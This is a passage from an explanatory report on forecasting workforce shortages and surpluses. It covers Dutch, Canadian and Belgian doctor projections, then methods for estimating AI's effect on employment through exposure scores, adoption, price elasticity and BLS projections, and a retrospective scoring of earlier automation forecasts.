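| Ontario, eye doctors | 2005 | 10 | 418 | 387 | +8.0 |

Roberfroid and colleagues concluded that the error grows with time. This is true within a single projection, as the French one from 1992 shows, but the horizon explains little of the difference in error between projections. The French projection from 1982 missed by more after six years than the one from 1992 did after twelve. The Australian projection was 3.4 percent too low after only two years because it overestimated how many doctors would retire.

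These are all projections of supply. Errors in demand can be much larger, as in the South Korean nurse forecasts.

A cleaner test uses the same model throughout and changes only the horizon. In *The accuracy of general practitioner workforce projections*, Van Greuningen, Batenburg and Van der Velden (2013) did this for general practitioners (GPs) in the Netherlands by backtesting, which means running today's model from a past year with the data available then and comparing the result with what happened. To project 2011 from 2006, for example, they started with the number of GPs in 2006, subtracted the expected leavers and added the expected entrants, using average rates from earlier years. They repeated this for every target year from 1998 to 2011, at three horizons and with three lengths of historical data, for a total of 126 projections.

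| Horizon | Error with 5 years of past data (%) | With 10 years (%) | With 15 years (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| 10 years | 4.9 | 7.0 | 9.1 | 7.0 |
| 15 years | 9.0 | 12.4 | 14.9 | 12.1 |

The average error was four times as large at 15 years as at five. An error of 12.1 percent is about 1,065 GPs, or roughly two years' intake into GP training. Most projections were too low because GPs stayed in work longer than earlier generations had. Using more historical data made the projections worse, although the researchers had expected it to help. The Dutch government's projections use 15 years of data and look 10 to 15 years ahead. With that much data, the error was 9.1 percent at 10 years and 14.9 percent at 15.

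A real forecast would probably have had larger errors. The researchers gave the model the actual number of trainees each year, which no forecaster could have known in advance. This was reasonable because the government had set that number partly on the model's advice. The researchers also lacked the data to test the demand side. Ascher (2005), in *Forecasting for Environmental Decision Making*, warns about backtests in general that a model that reproduces the past well can still fail if conditions change.

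### Revising every three years

In the Netherlands, an advisory committee of doctors, training institutions and health insurers has recommended since 1999 how many people should start each kind of specialist training. It updates its projections about every three years (Van Greuningen, Batenburg and Van der Velden, 2012, *Ten years of health workforce planning in the Netherlands*). A Dutch GP trains for nine years, but the committee adjusts how many people enter the last three, the GP training itself. A mistake in one round therefore affects about three years of trainees before the next round can start to correct it.

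The planners can't simply wait for the more accurate five-year projection. If they found a shortfall of 1,065 GPs five years ahead and tried to close it with five years of trainees, they would need to add about 210 trainees a year to an intake of about 500. Van Greuningen and colleagues think training institutions couldn't handle such swings, so they recommend keeping the long horizon and recalculating often.

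There is some evidence that this system works. The committee estimated that the country had 5 percent too few GPs in 2000 and almost no shortage in 2010, when there were only 1.7 vacancies for every 100 GPs. But the shortage estimates are the committee's own, and one of the researchers who judged the system a success had helped design its model. The balance also didn't last. In a letter to the lower house of parliament, Tweede Kamer's *Arbeidsmarktbeleid en opleidingen zorgsector* (2026), the minister described a current shortage of GPs and accepted the committee's advice to fund 1,028 training places, compared with an intake of 614 in 2009. The minister added that doctors weren't filling all the places already on offer, a problem that more frequent projections can't fix.

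### Projections that change their own outcome

A shortage warning that leads people to prevent the shortage will later look wrong. Suppose a legislature responds to the projected shortage of 13,100 workers in the simple occupation from the first section by funding enough extra entrants to close it. Ten years later, the forecast will appear to have missed by 13,100 workers, even though it was right about what would have happened without the funding.

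Ascher makes the same point about climate projections that assume governments won't act. If they do act, the difference between the projection and the outcome isn't a forecast error in the usual sense. So when a predicted shortage never comes, that alone doesn't show whether the warning was good or bad. People may have acted to prevent the shortage, but a forecaster can also claim this when there was never going to be one.

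The claim that a warning averted a shortage by attracting more students can be checked. If the number of entrants didn't rise after the warning, students can't have averted the shortage. If it did rise, rerunning the model with the actual number of entrants should make the shortage disappear. If a large shortage remains, something else in the model was wrong. For example, extra graduates explain only part of the error in the 2004 projection for US nurses.

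The new workers must also have had time to train. The Learning Policy Institute warned in 2016 of a teacher shortage in 2018, which left little time for anyone to enroll and graduate, so new students can't explain much of the difference between its projection and the outcome. The hardest part is judging whether more people would have entered the field anyway, as they might have in US nursing because of the two recessions.

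### Canada's move from surplus to shortage

A warning of a surplus can also cause a shortage by prompting too large a cut in training. Many Canadian doctors believe this happened in their country. In 1991, when most experts thought Canada had too many doctors, the health economists Morris Barer and Greg Stoddart delivered a report with 53 recommendations to the country's deputy health ministers. The provinces picked the easy ones, including a 10 percent cut in medical school places that began in 1993. By the late 1990s doctors' groups were warning of a shortage, and some analysts blamed the cut.

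Chan (2002), in *From Perceived Surplus to Perceived Shortage*, tested this by tracking how doctors entered and left practice. He adjusted the number of doctors per person for the aging population and for the growing share of female and older doctors, who on average billed for fewer services. The adjusted ratio peaked in 1993 and had fallen 5.1 percent by 2000. The country gained a net 1,040 doctors a year from 1990 to 1993 but only 313 a year from 1994 to 2000. By 2000 it had 5,093 fewer doctors than if the earlier pace had continued.

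| Cause | Fewer doctors by 2000 | Share of the total (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Longer training after medical school | 1,297 | 25 |
| Fewer foreign-trained doctors | 1,132 | 22 |
| End of a temporary surge in new doctors | 1,080 | 21 |
| More retirements | 863 | 17 |
| Smaller medical school classes, from cuts in the 1980s | 438 | 9 |
| The 10 percent cut of 1993 | 117 | 2 |
| Other | 166 | 3 |

The famous cut explains only 2 percent of the decline because students who started medical school in 1993 didn't graduate until 1997, and even the family doctors among them couldn't practice until 1999. The effect grew later, as the classes from 1997 on had about 158 fewer graduates a year than those just before. Over ten years, that adds up to about 1,600 doctors, or 2.7 percent of the number practicing in 2000.

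Longer training mattered more, although nobody intended it to reduce the number of doctors. Until 1993, medical graduates in most provinces could become general practitioners after a one-year internship. The provinces replaced this with a two-year residency to improve quality, and some also moved training places from family medicine to the specialties, which take even longer.

The temporary surge is a problem with the comparison. Between 1987 and 1992 more graduates chose the one-year internship, so they reached practice sooner and the inflow rose for a few years. It would have dropped back even if no policy had changed. Anyone who took the early 1990s as normal would have overestimated future supply.

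Evans and McGrail (2008), in *Richard III, Barer-Stoddart and the Daughter of Time*, doubt that the number of doctors fell short. They count 18.7 doctors per 10,000 people in 1991 and 19.0 in 2005, without Chan's adjustments, which explains much of the disagreement. They suggest that people had trouble finding a doctor because family doctors were working fewer hours, with direct patient care down 8.5 percent between 1993 and 2003 in one study they cite. But they also find that spending per person on doctors' services rose 30 percent after inflation between 1991 and 2007, which is hard to reconcile with a growing shortage of care.

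Both accounts agree that the 1993 cut came too late to cause the complaints of the 1990s. In *Anatomy of a Doctor Shortage*, Barer, Evans and colleagues (2007) call it mathematically impossible for the cut to have had a significant effect within a decade. Barer and Stoddart, who co-wrote the paper, were defending their own report, but the dates support them.

Canada's response was much larger than the cut. First-year medical school places rose 59 percent between 1997 and 2007, from 1,577 to 2,506. Evans and McGrail expected this to produce too many doctors over the next two decades. The pattern resembles the cobweb cycle in engineering, except that governments overreact instead of students. Australia also reversed course. In the 1990s its planners estimated a surplus of 2,419 GPs, and the government capped medical school places. In 2005 the planners projected a shortage of 639 GPs by 2013,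 and places increased again, according to *What will make a difference?*.

### Assumption drag

The Canadian surplus came from an outdated assumption. In 1964 a royal commission under Justice Emmett Hall recommended a large expansion of medical schools, assuming that the postwar baby boom would continue. Births fell by nearly 20 percent in the next two years, and the commission's population projection for 1991 was 25 percent too high. The medical schools expanded anyway, and enrollment stayed near its new level for two decades. The number of doctors per person rose 72 percent between 1968 and 1989.

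The political scientist William Ascher used the term "assumption drag" for forecasters' habit of keeping an assumption after the evidence has turned against it. *Forecasting* (Ascher, 1978) studied fifty years of expert forecasts of population, the economy, energy, transportation and technology, so the problem is much wider than labor shortages. Britain's official budget forecasters kept assuming that productivity would return to its pre-2008 growth rate long after that growth had stopped. When the Economics Observatory plotted their forecasts together, the lines all departed from the actual figures in the same direction.

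Belgium's doctor projections show how quickly an assumption can become outdated. From 1997, planners assumed that 100 of the 700 new doctors each year would come from abroad, in line with the past trend. After the European Union expanded in 2004, the number of visas for foreign doctors rose from 138 in 2005 to 430 in 2007. Roberfroid and colleagues reported in 2009 that the projections still didn't include this increase. Belgium's own limit on medical trainees had contributed to the increase by leaving hospitals short of junior doctors.

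Keeping an old assumption is understandable, because one or two unusual years may be noise, and a forecaster who reacts to every change will produce projections that swing wildly, as the US nursing projections may have done after the pandemic. In the Dutch backtest, however, GPs were steadily retiring later, so using 15 years of past data instead of five raised the error at the 15-year horizon from 9.0 to 14.9 percent.

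The clearest sign of assumption drag is a series of projections that all miss in the same direction, since random errors should fall on both sides over time. Regular revision helps only if planners also reconsider their assumptions. According to a letter to the Tweede Kamer, planners in an earlier Dutch round had been assuming that hospitals would do less work as care moved to GPs. They had to reconsider when it became clear that GPs were too busy to take on much more. They also raised their recommended intake after the national statistics office sharply increased its population forecast.

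### A procedure for planners

The decision should determine the horizon:

Horizon needed = years to change the intake + years until the next revision + years of training

The needed planning horizon is seven to eight years for Dutch GP training and 13 or 14 years for a medical school place. In the backtest, the average error was 7.0 percent at ten years and 12.1 percent at 15, so a planner who adjusts GP training instead of medical school intake can work with a considerably smaller error. This works only if enough medical graduates are available and want to train as GPs. Projections beyond the needed horizon are still useful for spotting trends such as an aging workforce, but nobody has to commit money based on them yet.

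The planner should then publish a range and name the assumption that moves the result most. In 2009 the Dutch committee projected a supply of 8,187 full-time-equivalent (FTE) GPs in 2019 and compared it with several estimates of demand:

| Assumption about demand | GPs required (FTE) | Gap (FTE) | Trainees needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the population changes | 7,807 | −380 | 476 |
| Experts' estimates of other trends added | 9,056 | 869 | 929 |
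| Nurse practitioners and others also take over some work | 8,512 | 325 | 732 |

The supply figure is the same in every row, so the experts' judgments about demand alone almost double the number of trainees needed. The average error in supply at ten years is 7.0 percent, or about 570 GPs, which is more than the surplus in the first row and the shortage in the last. Only the shortage of 869 exceeds that error, and it depends on expert estimates that the researchers haven't tested.

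Naming the assumption also gives people something specific to disagree about. In 2026 the Dutch minister rejected the committee's number for one group of psychologists because it assumed they would take over work from less specialized colleagues, which went against government policy. The minister used the committee's population-only scenario instead. Publishing assumptions can help forecasters too. Engelke, Heinisch and Schult (2019) found that errors in forecasts of German economic growth would have been about a quarter smaller if all the underlying assumptions had been correct.

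Since any of these numbers may be wrong, planners should prefer steps they can undo. Places in a three-year training program are easier to add than a new medical school, and easier to close again. Laws can be just as hard to reverse as a new school. The US limit on Medicare-funded residency places has lasted almost thirty years. Recruiting abroad can change quickly. Canada cut its funded places for foreign trainees from 210 to 77 in three years. But recruiting abroad may take doctors from countries that need them more, and Chan mentions reports of doctors leaving South Africa for Canada.

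Flexible training can make a workforce easier to adjust. Canada's old system let general practitioners return later to train as specialists, and Chan thinks this gave the country a reserve of doctors to fill gaps in particular specialties. When the one-year internship ended, new graduates got priority for training places, and the number of practitioners returning to train fell to its lowest level on record. The longer residency may still have been worth it for the quality of care, but the provinces should have counted the lost flexibility as a drawback.

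Finally, planners should set the date of the next revision and decide what evidence would make them act sooner. Belgium, which assumed 100 foreign doctors a year, could have promised to recalculate if the number passed 200, for example. Planners should do the same for effects they leave out. The latest Dutch plan, from December 2025, doesn't include the effect of new technology because the committee couldn't yet estimate it, so in practice the plan assumes an effect of zero. The next plan is due in late 2028 if the three-year cycle holds, and the committee could state now what would show that this assumption is wrong, such as a rise in the number of patients each GP can treat.

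## How to forecast the jobs AI will replace

To include AI in a job forecast, which the Dutch planners have not yet done, forecasters have to estimate in turn which tasks AI can do, how far employers adopt it, how much working time it saves, how much cheaper the service becomes, how much more of it people buy, and how many workers that takes. Researchers have patchy, partly outdated data for the first three and mostly assume the rest.

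*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), a paper on how organizations divide work between people and machines, treats AI exposure, adoption, the reassignment of tasks and the change in employment as separate stages. AI exposure is a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do, or is seen doing. Many people skip adoption and reassignment, and treat a list of tasks that AI can do as a list of jobs that will disappear.

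| Step | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What share of working time goes to tasks AI can do? | Ratings by experts and by AI models, many from 2023 |
| Adoption | For how much of that time do people actually use AI? | Business surveys and AI companies' usage records |
| Time saved | How much less labor does each unit of output take? | Experiments, in a limited range of jobs |
| Price | How much of the saving reaches the buyer? | Usually an assumption |
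| Quantity | How much more do people buy when the price falls? | Few measurements, often an assumption |
| Workers | How many workers does the new quantity take? | Arithmetic, if the earlier steps are right |

### How much working time AI saves

Capability, adoption and time saved combine into one number:

Labor saved per unit = share of working time on tasks where people use AI × time saved on those tasks

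OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has published one estimate of the share. In *The AI jobs transition framework*, Richmond (2026) started from older ratings of which tasks a language model could speed up, then compared each task's share of work-related ChatGPT conversations with its share of Americans' working time. A task whose share of conversations is half its share of working time counts as half in use. In the occupations that Richmond considers most at risk of automation, AI could help with tasks that take up 90.0 percent of working time, but the tasks in use came to only 23.8 percent. The usage data, from the second half of 2025, cover only consumer ChatGPT accounts, so they miss AI that companies build into their own systems, and OpenAI doesn't know what jobs the users have.

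Business surveys also show limited adoption. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* (2026) cites a Census Bureau survey in which fewer than one fifth of firms used AI for anything, and fewer still used it directly to produce goods or services.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a review that found AI raised productivity by 20 to 60 percent in most controlled studies and by 15 to 30 percent in most workplace experiments. These are gains in output per hour, so the percentage of time saved is smaller. A worker who produces 30 percent more per hour needs 23 percent less time for each unit. Many of the experiments involve programmers or customer service staff at firms that adopted AI early, so the gains may differ elsewhere. The studies also used older models, so the gains are probably larger with current ones.

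Employers may choose to automate less work than AI could do. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) models firms that can automate a task fully, partly or not at all. Each improvement in an AI system's accuracy costs more than the last, and for many tasks the extra cost eventually exceeds the value of the extra labor saved. Automating part of the task is then cheapest, even where full automation is technically feasible.

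### How price and demand turn time saved into jobs

Suppose 100 workers produce a service and AI cuts the labor time per unit by 10 percent. If customers buy the same amount, 90 workers are enough. But the service also becomes cheaper to provide, and customers may buy more of it. The size of that increase depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent.

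If labor is the only cost and the employer passes on the whole saving, the price also falls by 10 percent. With a constant elasticity:

Employment after ÷ employment before = (1 − labor saved per unit)^(1 − elasticity)

| Price elasticity | Change in quantity bought (%) | Change in employment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −10.0 |
| 0.5 | +5.4 | −5.1 |
| 1 | +11.1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | +17.1 | +5.4 |

The same technology can therefore cut or create jobs depending on the price elasticity of demand, which is not a property of the technology. The result also depends on the assumptions that labor is the only cost and that the employer passes the whole saving on to customers. If labor is only 60 percent of the cost, the price falls by 6 percent instead of 10. At an elasticity of 1.5, employment then falls by about 1 percent instead of rising, and the elasticity would have to be about 1.7 to keep it steady.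 If labor is the only cost but the employer keeps half of the saving as profit, employment falls by nearly 3 percent at an elasticity of 1.5. The example also holds wages constant, as most shortage projections do.

The next table applies the formula to Richmond's shares for the occupations most at risk, using the range of gains from workplace experiments. It assumes those gains apply to every task in use.

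| Tasks on which people use AI | Gain in output per hour (%) | Labor saved per unit (%) | Employment, elasticity 0.5 (%) | Employment, elasticity 1.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those in use in late 2025 | 15 | 3.1 | −1.6 | +1.6 |
| Those in use in late 2025 | 30 | 5.5 | −2.8 | +2.9 |
| All that AI could help with | 15 | 11.7 | −6.1 | +6.4 |
| All that AI could help with | 30 | 20.8 | −11.0 | +12.3 |

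Wider adoption makes the change in the number of jobs about four times as large, and doubling the productivity gain makes it nearly twice as large. Here, only the elasticity determines whether the number rises or falls.

The elasticity is the input with the weakest evidence, and Richmond calls it the "least directly observed" part of the framework. OpenAI had one of its own language models estimate, for each occupation, how much more people would buy over two to three years if the price fell by 10 percent. The model rated demand for firefighters among the least elastic, and demand for software developers and graphic designers among the most. Richmond considers the figures largely consistent with published research, but for teachers the model gave 0.3 to 0.45, while a study of Wisconsin teachers found 0.72. In the 10 percent example, the model's figures imply a loss of 6 to 7 percent of jobs,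 and the Wisconsin figure implies a loss of 3 percent.

Richmond's estimated elasticities have almost no correlation with exposure, so ranking occupations by exposure is a poor way to rank them by likely job losses. That conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. After also accounting for elasticity and the need for a human worker, Richmond puts 18 percent of US jobs at relatively high risk of automation in the short term. Another 24 percent may shrink as their tasks change, 12 percent could grow, and 46 percent are likely to change less. Richmond doesn't present these as job-loss forecasts, and OpenAI has an interest in how the public sees the effect of its products on jobs.

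Even when the elasticity of demand is above 1, people can lose jobs because AI can take some of the new work. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates AI workers competing with people for positions. Unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points at an elasticity of 1.5, but by only 0.7 points at 4 and 0.3 at 8. AI ends up doing about a third of the work in every case, but firms with more elastic demand create enough positions for both. At an elasticity of 1.5, reduced hiring accounts for 13.0 of the 21.6 jobs lost and layoffs for the other 8.6, so a forecaster who watches only layoffs would miss more than half of the loss.

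### The same assumption as in nurse forecasts

Labor time per unit corresponds to the workload assumption in the nurse forecasts, which sets how many patients each nurse can care for. AI would raise that number. The workload assumption mattered more than any other in the South Korean forecasts. Those that used a patient classification system had much larger errors than those that used the actual workload.

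Like the patient classification system, an exposure score describes how employers could staff the work. A job forecast taken directly from the score therefore uses a theoretical workload instead of a measured one. The South Korean forecasts projected too many nurses, whereas a forecast based on exposure scores would probably project too few workers.

In health care, the effect on jobs depends even more on the workload. Patients with insurance pay only part of the price, and Richmond's elasticity estimates for health and care occupations tend to be low. If the elasticity is close to zero, a 10 percent cut in nursing time per patient means nearly 10 percent fewer nurses. But hospitals might use the time saved to give each patient more care, in which case nursing time per patient wouldn't fall. Staffing records would show which happened.

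### What the BLS exposure categories measure

On August 27, 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) rated the AI exposure of 831 occupations as low, moderate, high or very high. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) explains how the agency combined five outside sources.

Three sources are theoretical. One, from 2020, uses survey respondents' ratings of how closely ten uses of AI relate to the abilities that jobs require. The other two, from 2023, use ratings of whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes. The ratings came from experts and the AI model GPT-4 for one source, and from the older GPT-3.5 Turbo for the other. The remaining two sources use records of what people do with AI, one with Anthropic's Claude and the other with Microsoft's Copilot.

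BLS converts each source's scores to percentile ranks, meaning the share of occupations with a lower score. It takes the median rank of the three theoretical sources and the median of the two usage sources, then uses a clustering algorithm to group occupations with similar pairs of medians. For example, an occupation with theoretical ranks of 0.70, 0.85 and 0.90 and usage ranks of 0.40 and 0.60 enters the algorithm as 0.85 and 0.50. Some sources don't cover every occupation, so BLS estimated 211 of the 4,155 ranks.

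Ranks make five different scales comparable, but they discard the amount of exposure. If AI became able to do twice as many tasks in every occupation, no occupation's rank would change. The categories can show which occupations are more exposed than others, but not how much of their work AI can do or how quickly that share is growing. The trade publication TechInformed reports that 206 occupations, about a quarter of the total, are in the very high group.

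BLS says its AI exposure categories are not forecasts of employment, wages, productivity, adoption or the replacement of workers. For example, customer service representatives and web developers both have very high exposure, but TechInformed reports that BLS projects 5 percent fewer customer service jobs and nearly 4 percent more web developer jobs by 2035. The categories also don't distinguish AI that does a task for a worker from AI that helps the worker do it.

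The theoretical sources also reflect AI as of mid-2023 or earlier, and most of the five sources ignore images and video. These limits affect a ranking less than an absolute score, but the ranking still goes out of date when AI improves faster at some kinds of work than at others. All five sources treat tasks as independent, although one task that AI can't do may keep a person in the job. Court reporters rank among the five most exposed occupations on some measures, but Richmond points out that in most places the law still requires a person to certify each transcript.

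Combining sources also hides where they disagree. Brookings notes that several clerical occupations rank high on potential exposure but low on current use. Employers may soon use AI more in those jobs, or something the ratings don't measure may be holding them back. The categories are most useful for choosing occupations in which to trace each step from AI capability to employment.

### How BLS puts AI into its projections

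BLS keeps the exposure categories separate from its employment projections, which do include some effects of AI. For 2025–35, BLS assumes that productivity and technology will improve at their historical pace. It explains that if AI raised productivity equally in every industry, output would be higher but projected employment wouldn't change, because BLS assumes full employment. Its method could account for productivity growing faster in some industries than in others, but BLS leaves out these differences because it has no data on how large they would be.

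According to BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* (2026), the agency adjusts its projections for particular occupations to account for AI, conservatively and only on convincing evidence. Most of these adjustments are in computing, the arts and media, law, and business, sales and office work.

*Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (Machovec, Rieley and Rolen, 2025) shows what evidence has convinced BLS to adjust a projection for new technology. In the early 2000s, digital cameras were already replacing film, so BLS projected that the number of photographic process workers would fall 23.6 percent between 2004 and 2014, even though employment data did not yet show a decline. The number fell 67 percent, from 86,300 to 28,800. In the 2010s, BLS made no adjustment for self-driving trucks because it expected regulation and safety concerns to delay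 them. The number of heavy truck drivers rose from about 1.7 million in 2012 to more than 2.2 million in 2023. BLS was right both times about whether to adjust, but it projected only about a third of the decline in photographic process workers.

For software developers, Machovec and colleagues weigh the time AI saves against the extra software people may buy when it gets cheaper. They conclude that the added demand will outweigh the time saved, and report projected employment growth of 17.9 percent between 2023 and 2033. As in the worked example, the result depends on elasticity, but the article doesn't give one, so readers can't check how close the two effects are.

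The job losses that BLS links to AI are small. BLS projected that from 2024 to 2034 the number of claims adjusters would fall 5.1 percent, medical transcriptionists 4.9 percent and customer service representatives 5.5 percent. A 10 percent labor saving with an elasticity of 0.5, as in the worked example, gives about the same loss. BLS projected that the number of radiologists, who already use AI to read scans, would grow 2.7 percent because of rising demand for health care. The declines seem modest next to the productivity gains of 15 to 30 percent in workplace experiments, even allowing for growth in underlying demand.

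BLS revises its projections as evidence arrives. In the 2024–34 edition, it projected 10.1 percent growth for computer and mathematical occupations. A year later, it projected 7.3 percent for 2025–35, even though it raised its projection for total employment growth from 3.1 to 3.5 percent. AI may explain part of the change, since computing is one of the areas BLS adjusted for AI, but BLS also expects demand for AI systems to create computing jobs.

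BLS also acknowledges that its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if technology advances much faster than it has in the past. BLS assumed an ordinary pace of change in its 2025–35 projections, so they aren't evidence that AI will have only a small effect on jobs.

### What happens when automation is fast

Several economists have modeled what BLS leaves out. Their models show which assumptions would produce rapid automation and how the labor market would respond, but not how likely rapid automation is.

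Job losses could start slowly even if AI is improving quickly. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), a job still needs a person as long as AI can't do at least one of its core tasks. If AI automates tasks independently of one another, the share of jobs that need no person is:

Share of jobs fully automated = (share of tasks automated)^(number of core tasks per job)

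| Share of tasks automated (%) | Jobs fully automated, 3 core tasks (%) | Jobs fully automated, 10 core tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12.5 | 0.1 |
| 80 | 51.2 | 10.7 |
| 90 | 72.9 | 34.9 |
| 95 | 85.7 | 59.9 |
| 99 | 97.0 | 90.4 |

If each job has ten core tasks that become automatable independently, and a job disappears only when AI can do all ten, automating the first half of all tasks eliminates almost no jobs, while going from 90 to 99 percent eliminates more than half of them. Small job losses so far would then be a poor guide to later losses. Similar tasks probably become automatable together, though, which would make the change less abrupt than this model predicts. Employers can also cut the number of workers in an occupation long before AI can do all of its tasks.

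AI might also learn the remaining tasks faster because people are doing them. In the *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) model, workers produce data as they work, and firms use it to train AI to do the same tasks. Data from one task can also help AI learn others, so automation can spread quickly through related work and leave other work untouched.

In other models, the tasks that aren't automated limit total output. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, describe tasks as "weak links" because more output from one can't make up for too little from another. Suppose a product needs two tasks, and output is 1 ÷ (1/A + 1/B), where A and B are the amounts of each. With 2 units of each, output is 1. If machines raise A to 20 while B stays at 2, output rises only to about 1.8, and it can't exceed 2 however large A gets.

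Jones and Tonetti fit a model of this kind to US data since 1950 and project it forward. If AI continues past patterns of automation, economic growth rises only to 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If AI instead makes the whole economy automate as quickly as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060, once machines have taken over the last weak links. They describe the projections as speculative and the numbers as preliminary, and they used ChatGPT to identify which tasks became automated each year. Still, the two results show how much a forecast depends on which part of the past the forecaster treats as typical.

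Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models the long run if AI can do all valuable work and computing power keeps growing. Computers eventually take over all the work that growth depends on, such as producing energy and doing research. People may still do other work, and even in automated tasks their labor has value because it saves computing power. If replacing an hour of someone's work would use computing power that could otherwise produce $60 of output, that person can earn $60 for the hour. But the economy keeps growing with computing power while wages don't, so workers' share of total income falls toward zero. Employment could remain high, so a forecast that counts only jobs would miss most of the change. Restrepo, who sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, gives no dates and assumes that AI can eventually replace even a therapist if it uses enough computing power.

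The speed of the transition matters even if the end point is the same. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) compares two paths to the same eventual level of automation. AI takes 14.6 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its final adoption on one path and 4.4 years on the other. Adoption follows an S-shaped curve, and the peak rate of displacement is proportional to the speed of adoption. Displacement peaks at about 2.6 percent of the workforce per year on the slow path, which implies a peak of nearly 9 percent on the fast one.

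Retraining programs can take only so many people at a time, so a faster wave of job losses means longer queues, and some workers give up. In Levy Yeyati's model, the share of displaced workers who leave the labor force for good rises from 8 percent on the slow path to 26 percent on the fast one. The 8 percent matches data on displaced workers, but the 26 percent depends on how many people the retraining system can handle, which Levy Yeyati had to assume. BLS projections exclude this kind of outcome because they assume full employment.

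### How much weight to give the historical record

The past record is a good reason to expect employment to adjust slowly to AI. BLS notes that technology usually displaces workers later than technologists expect, as with truck drivers. Past BLS evaluations found that projections were not much more accurate than assuming the mix of occupations would stay the same. AI adoption has so far lagged well behind what AI can do, and employment in highly exposed occupations has been fairly stable, according to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR).

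But this reasoning only holds while the pace of change stays roughly the same. BLS's published evaluations cover decades when technology changed the mix of jobs gradually, so they can't show how its method would perform if rapid improvements in AI changed that mix much faster. Brookings notes that the mix of occupations changed more in the 1910s, 1940s and 1950s than it has recently.

There is also some evidence that AI could change work faster than earlier technologies did. Levy Yeyati cites research showing that generative AI has spread through workplaces faster than personal computers did. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), economists and other experts considered scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. Even in the slow scenario, AI handles half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. AI agents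 already often finish software tasks of that length, so the slow scenario now looks too cautious, at least for programming.

The average economist in the survey gave moderate or rapid AI progress a 61.4 percent chance. If progress is rapid, with AI better than people at most mental and physical tasks, economists expected the share of adults in the labor force to fall from 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050. They attributed about half of the decline, or around 10 million jobs, to AI. This loss is large but much smaller than models of full automation would imply.

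Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagreed about the long run mostly because they expected very capable AI to affect the economy differently, and much less because they expected AI to improve at different speeds. How time savings affect prices, demand and jobs therefore deserves at least as much research as AI's capabilities. Better measurements of how much demand responds to price in a few large occupations, such as customer service and programming, would probably improve job forecasts more than another ranking of occupations by their exposure to AI.

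Until those exist, a forecaster should use the historical pace as one scenario and faster automation as another, and publish the labor saving, adoption and elasticity assumed in each. It also helps to decide in advance what evidence would shift weight toward the faster scenario. The most useful evidence would be labor productivity in heavily exposed industries growing well above its past rate for several years, since BLS holds its assumption about that growth fixed for lack of data. A steady rise in the share of exposed tasks for which people use AI would be an earlier but weaker sign, because people can use AI for a task without saving much time. Richmond found that share to be 23.8 percent in the most at-risk occupations.

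## How AI job forecasts have scored so far

Some forecasts of the jobs computers would take are now old enough to score. In the best known, *The Future of Employment* (2013), Frey and Osborne estimated that about 47 percent of US employment was at risk of computerization. Newspapers and politicians have often quoted the figure as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would disappear.

### What the 47 percent estimate claimed

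Frey and Osborne asked machine learning experts to judge whether 70 occupations could be automated with the best equipment of the time and enough data. They then trained an algorithm on those judgments and used it to estimate the probability that each of another 632 occupations could be automated, based on features such as negotiating or looking after customers. They classed occupations with a probability above 70 percent as high risk, and these employed 47 percent of workers.

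The figure is an early AI exposure score. Osborne and Frey wrote in *Automation and the future of work* (2018) that their 2013 study "wasn't even a prediction", because it estimated what technology could do and left out the pace of automation. That is mostly fair, although the study did suggest a period of perhaps a decade or two, which many readers took as a deadline. If it was one, the forecast should come true between 2023 and 2033. US employment grew 10.9 percent between 2015 and 2025, so the study is failing badly as a forecast of total jobs.

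Other researchers produced much lower estimates. A team at the University of Mannheim put 9 percent of jobs at risk. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, put 14 percent at risk, with another 32 percent facing a 50 to 70 percent risk. Both started from the same 70 expert judgments. Osborne and Frey objected that the Mannheim model included workers' sex, education and income, so it rated a female taxi driver with a doctorate as safer than a man who had driven for decades. They also reported that their own model predicted the experts' judgments better than the OECD's did for occupations left out of training.

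That check measures how well a model reproduces what experts thought in 2013, not whether the experts were right. In one case, the experts had rated waiters as not automatable, but the algorithm rated them as automatable. Osborne and Frey cited Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, as proof that the algorithm was correct, but Eatsa closed its restaurants in 2019.

### What happened to the jobs at risk

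The OECD's risk scores correctly predicted which jobs would grow more slowly, but the high-risk jobs did not disappear. Across 21 countries, employment grew 6 percent in high-risk jobs and 18 percent in low-risk jobs between 2012 and 2019. Every country gained jobs overall, and the countries with more jobs at risk did no worse than the others.

Frey and Osborne's own scores did less well in the United States. ITIF (2022), a technology think tank that regards warnings of mass job loss as alarmism, compared them with the change in employment from 2013 to the end of 2021. Riskier occupations tended to grow more slowly, but the correlation was only 0.26, so the scores account for about 7 percent of the differences in growth. Employment of insurance underwriters, rated the most at risk, grew 16.4 percent, while employment of recreational therapists, rated the safest, fell 8.9 percent.

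In 2022, Michael Handel, an economist at the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), listed 27 occupations that well-known books and papers on automation had used as examples of vulnerable jobs. He compared their growth from 2008 to 2018 with what BLS had projected. The table shows some of these occupations.

| Occupation | Projected change, 2008–18 (%) | Actual change (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreters and translators | +22.2 | +49.4 |
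| Customer service representatives | +17.7 | +32.0 |
| Heavy truck drivers | +12.9 | +8.9 |
| Cashiers | +3.5 | +2.8 |
| Reporters and journalists | −6.3 | −28.3 |
| Computer programmers | −2.9 | −41.3 |
| Telemarketers | −11.1 | −50.9 |
| All the cited occupations | +7.8 | +7.5 |
| All US occupations | +10.1 | +6.6 |

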